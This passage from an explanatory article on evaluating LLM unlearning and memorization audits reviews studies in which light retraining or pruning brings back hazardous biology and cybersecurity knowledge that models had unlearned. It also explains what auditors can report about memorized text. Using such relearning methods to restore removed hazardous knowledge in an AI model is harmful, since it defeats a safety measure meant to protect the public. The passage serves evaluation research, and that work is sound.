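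Passing an ordinary test right after unlearning doesn't show that a model meets this standard. A relearning test trains the model a little further and checks whether the material comes back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran this test on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. After modest training, two versions regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities.

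The training data determines what such a test can show. *BLADE* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, retrained its models on the facts they had unlearned. The method had brought a measure of remaining knowledge close to zero, but the retraining weakened the unlearning. This is weak evidence that the facts were still in the weights, because a model that had lost them could have learned them again.

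*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides better evidence. Training on a few biology texts brought back forgotten knowledge about cybersecurity, and the reverse also worked. Training on texts unrelated to either subject did not bring the knowledge back. The biology texts are unlikely to have contained the cybersecurity answers, so most of that knowledge must have stayed in the weights. Pruning also restored much of the lost accuracy, and it can hardly teach a model new facts because it only sets some weights to zero.

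A model that was never trained on the material makes a good control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when they are trained on harmless data. Ideally, a model retrained without that content would not. If both models improved equally at reproducing the content, the new training data would be the more likely source.

Models with almost identical accuracy on the forgotten material can also differ in how much of it comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared such models and found that one method consistently allowed less to return. Accuracy straight after unlearning therefore doesn't measure how much of the material is left.

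Relearning does not always succeed. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), after a model that handles both images and text had unlearned some visual knowledge, training it on 20% of the forgotten data raised its accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This is encouraging, but it shows only that this kind of training recovers little. Another method might still recover the knowledge, as extra training did with the newspaper articles in ChatGPT.

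### What an auditor can report

An audit can show that a model holds at least a certain amount of memorized text, as measured by a particular procedure. For the Wikipedia passage, the auditor could report that OLMo 2 32B, given the preceding 50 tokens and sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, produces the text with a probability of 0.001, and that at most four of 5,000 comparable unseen passages score as high. The report should also say where the unseen passages came from, which version of the model the auditor tested, and how many other passages and prompts the auditor tried. For a commercial chatbot, it should mention any filters or web search.

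If an auditor tests 3,000 passages drawn at random from a collection and detects memorization in none of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the same test would detect it in fewer than 0.1% of the collection's passages. In a collection the size of Books3, nearly 200 books could still be fully memorized. The 0.1% limit also doesn't cover memorization that the test can't detect.

Even combined, these tests cannot measure how much text a model stores in total. The only general upper limits come from the model's size, and they are far above what any audit has recovered. A thousand complete novels extracted from a 70-billion-parameter model would account for only about 0.1% of its estimated capacity. The audit would not show how much of the remaining capacity holds text, facts or skills, or whether the model uses it at all.
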